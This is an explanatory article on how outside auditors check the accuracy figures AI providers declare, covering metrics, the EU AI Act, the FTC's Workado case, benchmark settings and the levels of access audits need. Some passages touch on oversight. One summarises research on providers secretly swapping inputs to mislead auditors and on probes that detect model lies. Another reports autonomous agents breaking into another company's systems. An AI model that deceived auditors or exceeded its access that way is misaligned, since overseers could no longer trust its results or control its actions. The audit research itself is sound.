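# Third-party verification of the declared accuracy of AI systems

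## What a declared accuracy figure is and why providers publish one

In third-party verification of declared accuracy, an outside body tests an AI system and compares the result with the figure its provider has published. The provider is the company or public body that builds the system and puts it on the market. A declared figure is any number the provider publishes about how often the system gets things right, such as a percentage in an advertisement, a benchmark score in a launch announcement or an error rate in the file of a medical device. Deployers are the organisations that use the system in their own work, such as hospitals, banks and police forces. They often have to decide whether to buy a system before they have any results of their own, so they rely on the declared figure.

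Professional product assessors classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider tests its own system. In a second-party check, the customer tests it, as when a hospital runs a skin-lesion classifier on its own archive of photographs before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the tester is an auditor who neither made the system nor intends to use it. Nearly every declared figure begins as a first-party result. Such a figure can still be correct, and the provider usually knows the system better than anyone else. But the provider has a product to sell, and it also chose the test cases, the measure and when to stop testing.

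### The basic measures

Most of the common measures can be calculated from one small table. Suppose a provider tests a melanoma detector on 10,000 photographs of moles, each from a different person. These photographs are called the test set. Laboratory examination or a period of follow-up has established whether each mole was a melanoma, and the method used to establish this is called the reference standard. Twenty of the moles are melanomas. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of a rare disease.

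| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector answers "yes" | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Detector answers "no" | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The next table shows five measures calculated from these counts, alongside the scores of a "detector" that ignores the photograph and always answers "no".

| Measure | Definition | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
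| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 9,499 / 10,000 = 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of real melanomas that the system flags | 18 / 20 = 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless moles that the system leaves unflagged | 9,481 / 9,980 = 95% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of "yes" answers that are right | 18 / 517 = 3.5% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "no" answers that are right | 9,481 / 9,483 = 99.98% | 99.8% |

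The names in brackets are the ones machine-learning engineers use. Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the counts, so the rarity of the disease does not directly affect them. The two predictive values each use one row, so rarity affects them a great deal. This detector catches nine melanomas in ten, but about 29 of every 30 people it flags have nothing wrong with them, because harmless moles far outnumber melanomas.

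A detector usually computes a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, at which the score becomes a "yes". A lower threshold might catch the two missed melanomas but also cause more false alarms. The table of counts therefore describes the detector at only one operating point. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes performance across all of them. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Calculated from only the yes-or-no answers above, with ties counted as half, the AUC would be 0.925. A detector that always answers "no" produces only ties, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, even though its plain accuracy is high. However,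 AUC does not show the 499 false alarms.

A system that states probabilities is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance of melanoma turn out to be melanomas. Suppose the detector gave each of the 517 people it flagged a 90% chance of cancer. Only 3.5% of them have it, so the calibration would be terrible, but the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change. Conversely, a system that gave all 10,000 people a 0.2% chance would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but useless to them.

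### The detector with "99.8% accuracy"

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) begin *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical study of the European Union's accuracy rules, with a real skin-cancer app that reportedly detected melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system which always predicted its absence could score about as well. In the invented test above, such a system scores exactly 99.8% and beats a detector that finds 18 of 20 melanomas. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equal errors, although few patients would consider them equally bad.

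The original claim was narrower than the version that circulated. The Associated Press item, carried as HealthLeaders' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), concerns DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses a photograph of a lesion almost instantly. The item's headline gives the figure as an accuracy rate "in ruling out cancer". That most naturally reads as a negative predictive value, meaning that 99.8% of the lesions the system cleared were free of cancer.

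Whether 99.8% is impressive depends on the share of cancers among the lesions tested, which the headline leaves out. If it was 0.2%, always answering "no" does equally well. If it was 5%, as it might be among patients already referred by a doctor, always answering "no" would reach only 95%, and a system with a specificity of 95% would need a sensitivity of about 96% to reach 99.8%. A very good detector and a system that always answers "no" can therefore have the same figure. This comparison shows only that the figure can't be interpreted without knowing what was counted and on whom, and it would be unfair to Skin Analytics to treat it as a finding about DERM.

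### How a declared figure can mislead

The provider may not have measured the figure as stated. It may have tested a different version of the system from the one on sale, excluded blurred photographs, or reported the best of several runs. Its marketing department, or someone else, may also have mislabelled the result, for example by omitting the words "in ruling out cancer" from a negative predictive value. An auditor who repeats the stated procedure on the same system and the same cases has a good chance of catching such errors.

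If a provider faithfully followed a poor procedure, repeating the measurement won't expose the problem, because it will give the same bad number. In a review of skin-cancer apps that classify photographs of lesions, a team led by Jon Deeks at Birmingham and Hywel Williams at Nottingham found nine studies covering six apps. According to Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis*, the studies were small and of poor quality overall. Six compared the app with histology, meaning laboratory examination of the tissue. The other three compared it with experts' recommendations, so an app that shared the experts' mistakes would have been marked right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Skin Monitoring Apps Fail to Detect Melanomas*, Deeks also complained that users were not told the error rates, including that one melanoma in ten was missed. The review is several years old, so its verdict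 on those six apps should not be applied to current systems, but any provider could make the same mistakes in its studies today.

Finally, a figure can be honestly reported and properly measured and still not hold where the deployer uses the system. Predictive values, for example, depend on how common the condition is. If the detector in the table is used in a specialist clinic where one mole in five is a melanoma, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive predictive value rises from 3.5% to 82% and its negative predictive value falls from 99.98% to 97.4%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity tend to change too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that melanoma looks different in different populations and that a test set may not represent images from different devices. Rechecking the provider's own test set will not reveal these differences, so someone has to test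 the system on cases like the deployer's.

Because these faults are independent of one another, an auditor can confirm that a figure is exactly right without helping the buyer judge whether the system will work in her clinic.

### Where the figures come from

Advertising is the least constrained source of accuracy figures. The seller picks the measure, and often only general rules against misleading claims limit how it words the result. Advertisements therefore usually give a high percentage with no denominator.

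Companies that release large general-purpose models normally publish a launch report with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is often accuracy in the strict sense, the share of questions answered correctly. Companies use the table mainly to rank the new model against its rivals and predecessors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a mismatch between evaluation that compares models with one another, which dominates machine-learning research, and evaluation of how a system will perform in a particular application, which is what a deployer needs. A bank that wants to know how many of its own loan files a model will misread may have little use for a two-point benchmark lead, even if the lead is real.

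Makers of medical devices must assemble evidence of performance for regulators before they can sell. The resulting files are usually the most informative accuracy declarations, whether voluntary or compulsory. They tend to report sensitivity and specificity against a named reference standard for a stated intended use, which gives an auditor specific claims to test.

The newest reason to publish an accuracy figure is the EU AI Act, which requires providers to declare the accuracy of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts CVs, or rates loan applicants' credit, and safety components in products such as surgical robots.

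### The duty to declare accuracy under the AI Act

The duty to declare accuracy comes from Article 15, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state, in the instructions that accompany the system, its levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics used. On its own, paragraph 3 does not require the provider to give the number of test cases or a margin of error.

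Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires more. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise it, the provider must name the metrics, explain why they suit the particular system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. This documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, while the deployer gets the instructions. An outsider with only the instructions may therefore see the figure without the reasoning behind it. Most providers may assess their own conformity, so in many cases no third party will have looked at either document before the system goes on sale.

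In its request for technical standards, the Commission explained "accuracy" in the Act as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing it with "statistical accuracy". The word therefore does not refer to plain accuracy, the first measure in the table above. A provider can meet the duty with sensitivity and specificity, or with a different measure if the system transcribes speech or ranks job applicants. This is sensible because plain accuracy can be misleading for rare diseases. It also lets the provider pick a flattering measure, and the main restraint is that Annex IV requires the provider to justify the choice.

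The Act also does not set a percentage above which accuracy becomes "appropriate". European product statutes generally set the result to be achieved and leave technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a uniform threshold could not work, as their melanoma case illustrates. A system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients ought to do better than the dermatologist, whereas one that only supports a general practitioner might do some good at a lower level of accuracy. They concede that leaving the level open also allows bad choices that end in harm. For an auditor, whether the declared figure is true and whether the declared level is good enough are therefore separate questions. Measurement can answer the first, but the second also requires a judgement about how many missed cancers are tolerable, and for whom.

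### Standards and dates

The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in the method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Union's Official Journal lists it, a system that complies has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that the authorities would then have to show that the system does not meet the law. Accuracy is one of the ten subjects on which the Commission asked for standards.

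European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies writing the harmonised standards missed a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary short cut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry, and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next edition. A year later, only the harmonised standard on quality management systems had appeared, and the others were still in development.

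The accuracy standard has been renumbered, so older accounts cite the wrong document. They give it as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), but that number now belongs to a draft on transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 of the series, prEN 18229-4, and robustness is Part 5. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July 2026, already lists Part 2 under its new title. DIN, the German standards body, still lists it under the old title, but the abstract in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is about transparency, with a draft due in January 2027. DIN opened its project for the accuracy part only on 4 August 2026, and its entry listed no draft text. The scope in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, so thresholds for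 particular uses look unlikely.

A more specialised draft standard is further along. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18281 Artificial Intelligence* describes a standard for evaluating computer vision systems, such as a detector that works from photographs of moles. The standard covers how to select, carry out and interpret the measurements, and sets requirements for the metrics it describes. DIN (2026) lists a public enquiry from 10 April to 10 June 2026.

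The European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, replaces the general starting date of 2 August 2026 with two later dates. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as exam scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A melanoma detector would normally come under the 2028 date.

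Two further provisions limit the duty's initial effect. The Commission can limit how several requirements, including Article 15, apply where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may also keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change. A detector on sale in the summer of 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without Article 15 requiring its provider to declare an accuracy figure.

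## Turning the declared figure into a claim that can be tested

Before an auditor can test a figure like "95% accurate", she has to write out what the system should do, on which cases, and what result would count as falling short. A full claim specifies nine things, which the table below gives for the hypothetical melanoma detector.

| Element | What the auditor writes down | Melanoma detector |
|---|---|---|
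| System version | The release, and any settings that affect the answers | Version 2.1, default settings |
| Operating point | The score at which the answer becomes "yes" | 0.30 |
| Task | What goes in and what question the system answers | From one photograph, decide whether a mole is a melanoma |
| Population | Whose cases, from where and when | Adults in Britain whose family doctor was worried about a mole, 2026 |
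| Unit of counting | What counts as one case | One mole |
| Reference standard | How anyone knows the right answer | Laboratory examination, or a year of follow-up if nobody removed the mole |
| Metric | The measure or measures | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Acceptance threshold | The level the result has to reach | At least 90% and at least 95% |
| Refusals and unusable inputs | How they enter the score | A rejected photograph counts as "yes", because the patient then has to see a doctor |

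The operating point is the detector's threshold and determines what happens to one patient, while the audit's acceptance threshold determines whether the claim passes.

The unit of counting can change the result a great deal. A specificity of 95% per mole means that one harmless mole in 20 sets off a false alarm. If a person photographs ten harmless moles and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A provider who counts moles and a clinic that counts patients will therefore report very different figures for the same detector.

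How the provider counts unusable inputs matters just as much. Suppose the detector rejects five of the 20 melanoma photographs as blurred and catches 14 of the other 15. Its sensitivity is 93% if the provider leaves out the rejected photographs, 70% if it counts them as misses, and 95% if it counts them as "yes" answers. All three figures are defensible, depending on what happens to a patient whose photograph the detector rejects.

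Most declared figures leave several of the nine elements blank, so somebody has to fill them in. If the auditor does it alone, the provider can object after a bad result that she tested something it never claimed. Getting the provider's written agreement before the test is safer. If the provider won't agree, the auditor can use what a buyer would reasonably take the figure to mean, and say in her report that she did so.

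### Four choices behind the number

Some blanks, such as the release number, are matters of fact, but others require a judgement about which errors matter. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sort these judgements into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against one another, measuring them on representative data, and setting an acceptable level.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe one way to make a metric reflect the relative harm of different errors: multiply one kind of error by a factor. The invented detector missed two melanomas and raised 499 false alarms, while the "detector" that always answers "no" missed 20 and raised none. If a missed melanoma is as bad as U needless referrals, the real detector does less harm when 2U + 499 is smaller than 20U, or when U is above about 28. Plain accuracy sets U at 1, so it ranks the useless system higher. Doctors might well disagree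 about whether U should be 20 or 200, and some people would reject any metric that puts a death and a wasted appointment on the same scale.

A provider that wants a single figure from several metrics has to balance them, and the result depends on the method. For the detector's same 10,000 answers, balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 92.5%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is only 6.7% because nearly all the alarms are false. The F2 score, which gives recall more weight, is 15%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that an outsider has trouble inferring the priorities behind an F-score because the weighting isn't linear, and they favour reporting the component metrics separately. An auditor should ask for the table of counts, from which she can calculate any of these metrics.

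The usual way to build a test set is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same as in the whole dataset. This gets difficult when there are many groups. A developer can match the proportions of women, of older people and of people with dark skin and still have almost no older women with dark skin in the test set. The overall figure may then be correct without showing how accurate the system is for them. The claim should therefore name any group for which the provider asserts a separate figure.

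The acceptable level is the hardest part of the claim to settle from outside. "As good as a dermatologist" could refer to the average dermatologist or the best one, and the comparison could be on sensitivity, specificity or both. Every measurement also has a margin of error, so the claim has to specify whether the whole margin or only the central estimate must reach the acceptable level. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by using the declared figure as the level, but she still has to decide in advance how large a shortfall would refute it.

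### Workado's 98%

The American company Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that marks text as human or AI-written. It advertised the tool as 98%, or sometimes 98.3%, accurate and able to detect text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* against the company, Workado took the underlying model from the internet for free and had no part in building or training it. Two students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis.

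The 98% was a real result from testing the model on research abstracts like those it was trained on. The students had trained it to tell abstracts written by people from abstracts written by ChatGPT. Their model card, Hugging Face's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives 98.2% accuracy, 96.8% precision and 99.7% recall. With equal numbers of human and AI abstracts, those figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

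Workado's advertisement kept the metric but changed most of the rest of the claim. The population changed from research abstracts to marketing copy, blog posts and school essays, and from ChatGPT alone to several AI systems. The unit also changed, because the students scored whole abstracts while Workado's tool colour-coded individual sentences. The FTC alleged that Workado never tested the tool under these new conditions. The students had published test results for their model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

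That last figure is a sensitivity, but the FTC called it an accuracy rate when it announced the case in April 2025. It said that "independent testing" had found the product 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were also the people who built the model. If both published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The detector was nearly useless to a copywriter who wanted to know whether a detector would catch her AI-written text, but it would have falsely accused far fewer students than a coin toss. Even so, the overall accuracy of 74.5% is far below the advertised 98%.

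Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in August 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may not advertise how well any AI-content detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes the claim. The evidence must also be timely, which is a real burden for a product that has to recognise the output of new models. Workado must keep:

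- its test protocols, with the reasons for its methods and metrics
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each class
- a record of how it processed the test data, and whether it did the same to the training data
- a record of the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses
- its statistical analyses, including tables of right and wrong answers.

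This is close to a legal version of the claim template. It doesn't mention the operating point or unusable inputs, although a general clause covers any other records that experts would consider relevant. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and the order lasts 20 years.

However, the order leaves outsiders with little to check. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector, but the agency declined, saying the existing provisions were adequate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had also listed a requirement that the company describe the supporting evidence on its website. The final order still mentions such a provision but doesn't contain one. The FTC can demand the records with ten days' notice, but customers see only the advertised figure.

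### Prompts, tools, attempts and compute

For a language model, the phrase "system version" leaves out much of what affects the score. The score depends on the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and how much computation it may spend on each answer (test-time compute). It also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its commands to the tools.

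OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, when most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that this score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI's own test of the model, published on 18 April 2025, gave a score closer to 10%. According to Gülen (2025), this matched a lower score that OpenAI had also published. But the 25% figure had circulated without the settings, and many readers concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated.

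Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for the gap: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, it may have used more compute, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI ran 180 and Epoch AI ran 290. The problems alone probably don't explain it. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems, which would be only 16% of OpenAI's 180 even if all 29 were among them. OpenAI had also changed the model before release. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each factor contributed. Both scores also rest on a faulty set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a major update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of them.

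Later experiments changed one thing at a time. The next table gives results from two Epoch AI publications, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) and a newsletter on why benchmark scores are hard to compare.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the limit on text processed | GPT-5, FrontierMath | 25% to 29% |
| Credit for any success in 32 attempts | GPT-5, FrontierMath | 29% to 46% |
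| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Programming interface to the model | MiniMax's model, tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points, by MiniMax's own account |
| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Between 74% and 80%, within chance variation |

The settings matter most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Epoch AI found that most developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, closely matched its own, so a mismatch like o3's is not typical of all declared scores.

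Testers also have to decide how to handle runs that fail for technical reasons. Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 solved one of 48 especially hard FrontierMath problems, a score of 2%. Network errors and timeouts had affected eight of the 48 runs, and Epoch AI generally marked such cases wrong. If the model had solved all eight, its score could have been as high as 19%. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use could end a coding benchmark run that would otherwise have succeeded, and then ran the benchmark under six different resource limits.

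A testable claim about a language model therefore specifies the prompt, scaffold, tools, limits and number of attempts, and how the system picks its final answer if it gets several attempts. Epoch AI publishes most of this for FrontierMath, including the full prompt, a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and a 30-second limit on each piece of code. Even so, a bug caused GPT-5 to run at its "medium" reasoning setting instead of the intended "high" in the 32-attempt experiment. Epoch AI found and disclosed the error, but a reader who had only the score could not have noticed it.

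### When the metric's name misleads

A familiar name for a metric can mislead readers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for language models. The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A buyer who saw a rate of 60% would naturally but wrongly conclude that 60% of the model's answers are false.

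Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 8 and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it guessed wrongly on 8 of the 10 questions it did not answer correctly. Another model answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 24 and declines 36, for a rate of 40%. The model with the lower rate gives three times as many false answers. The rate is a sensible measure of whether a model declines questions it cannot answer correctly, but a deployer who wants to know how often she will read something false needs the number of false answers as a share of all questions. The auditor should write the numerator and denominator into the claim rather than rely on the metric's name to define it.

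### Average accuracy and repeated success

A deployer who uses an agent every day also needs to know how likely it is to keep succeeding. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

That holds for eight different tasks drawn at random. For eight attempts at the same task, the chance of eight successes depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest averages 90% and succeeds in all eight attempts on 90% of tasks. An agent with a 90% chance on every task has the same average but succeeds in all eight attempts on only 43% of tasks. Other mixtures with that average fall in between, as long as one attempt doesn't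 affect the next. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them for a task, a tester makes N attempts and counts the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are:

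- pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains the pass@k formula as an average over every possible group of k attempts. If four of five attempts succeed, there are ten possible groups of three. All ten contain a success, so pass@3 is 100%, but only four consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 40%. The success rate across the five attempts is 80%. Pass@k matters to a deployer only if she can tell which attempt succeeded, as a programmer sometimes can by running tests on the code.

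The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is large in practice. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% all three times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores fell by a factor of two to three from the first measure to the second. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run, and few state how many runs they used.

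*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows). The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

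Their consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, and one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.64. A task that it never solves scores a perfect 1, so an auditor should never accept a consistency score without the accuracy beside it. The study is fairly narrow, with one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks, and newer models have come out since. But an auditor can easily use the same method, running each case several times and reporting the share of cases in which every run succeeds.

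### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a provider advertises that "our agent resolves 90% of refund requests". "Resolves" might mean that the agent made the right decision, or only that the customer stopped writing. The 90% might also leave out the requests that the agent passed to an employee. If it passes on 20% of requests and decides 90% of the rest correctly, it has correctly handled 72% of the total. A version that an auditor could test, with invented details, would read:

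> Release 3.2 of the agent runs with the provider's default prompt, the order-lookup and refund tools, and a limit of 50,000 tokens and one attempt per request. It pays or rejects a refund when its confidence score is 0.8 or higher, and passes every other request to an employee. The claim covers refund requests that customers of European online clothing shops send in English by email or chat in 2026. One request is one case, however many messages it takes. Two trained employees separately apply the shop's written policy to determine the right decision, and a supervisor decides where they differ. The agent makes the right decision on at least 90% of requests and wrongly pays out on no more than 1%. When the auditor runs each request five separate times, the agent is right all five times on at least 80% of requests. Requests that it passes to an employee, leaves unfinished or loses to a software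 fault count as failures. The auditor excludes requests with no readable text and reports how many there were.

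## Getting access and confirming that the system tested is the one sold

Once the auditor has written out the claim, she needs access to the system. The checks she can run depend on how much access the provider gives her. The table lists the usual levels, from least to most access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets her check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The final output for each case she submits | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity at the provider's operating point, and consistency when she repeats a case |
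| Scores | The number behind each answer, or a language model's probabilities for its words | AUC, calibration, and results at other operating points |
| Internal activations | The intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer | Whether an answer really came from the case she submitted |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model, which she can run on her own computers | All of the above, without showing the provider her test cases, and with certainty that the model stays the same throughout |
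| Training data | The cases from which the model learned | Whether any test cases were among them |

An auditor can check most declared figures with access only to the system's answers, which researchers call black-box access. A programming interface lets her submit 10,000 cases overnight, whereas with a chat window she may have to paste in each one by hand. A legal research tool depends on its prompts, search software and database as well as its model's weights, so an auditor who has only the weights can test the model but not the tool that lawyers buy.

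Providers have reasons to refuse deeper access, including protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people in the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders have used even ordinary interfaces to extract training data and to train copies of a model. An auditor without a legal right of access has to negotiate for it, and the terms can matter as much as the level of access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

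### How much deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of deeper access with that of more queries and more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to carry out an audit task using the information available at a given level of access. They tested combinations of access level, number of queries and probe size, running each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

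In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as its loan approval rates for men and women. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and the probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information an auditor needs, and her main problem is getting enough of them.

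The results were very different for detecting altered answers, where the simulated provider sometimes ran the model on a different input from the one the auditor had submitted and reported that result as the answer. The researchers chose replacement inputs that closely resembled the originals but produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the other settings, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Even with full access, the average AUC was only about 0.7. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it, but the early layers probably still hold a good deal of information about that input.

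The researchers also trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer, the one closest to the output, raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. However, probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more access or data sometimes lowered that second score.

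Goyal and colleagues did not test a plain accuracy check, but accuracy, like the gap between groups, is an average over outputs. An auditor who doubts a detector's 90% sensitivity should therefore probably ask for more melanoma photographs before she asks for internal layers. Extra cases would take her more work than they took the simulated auditor, because somebody has to establish whether each mole was a melanoma, whereas the gap between two groups' predictions can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

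The average is also useful only if the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary customers. A provider that recognised her account could have a better model, or even a dermatologist, answer her queries, and she would be unlikely to notice from yes-or-no outputs. Buying the product anonymously is a cheap way to reduce this risk. Looking at internal layers might help too, but the exact gains in these experiments came from tiny classifiers with five input features and may not hold for a system that analyses photographs.

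### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal research companies, sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by searching a legal database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) independently tested such claims.

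Thomson Reuters refused three requests from the Stanford-led team for access to its general research tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which it offered only to law firms at the time. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters product that draws only on the company's library of guides and articles, and compared it with LexisNexis's general tool, Lexis+ AI.

The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later select the ones that the tools got wrong. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so they pasted the questions into the chat window one at a time. They graded the answers by hand, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer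 or gave no sources for its key statements. The table shows the results, including those for the Westlaw tool, which the team tested later.

| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 22 March to 22 April | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 23 to 27 May | 42% | 25% | 33% |

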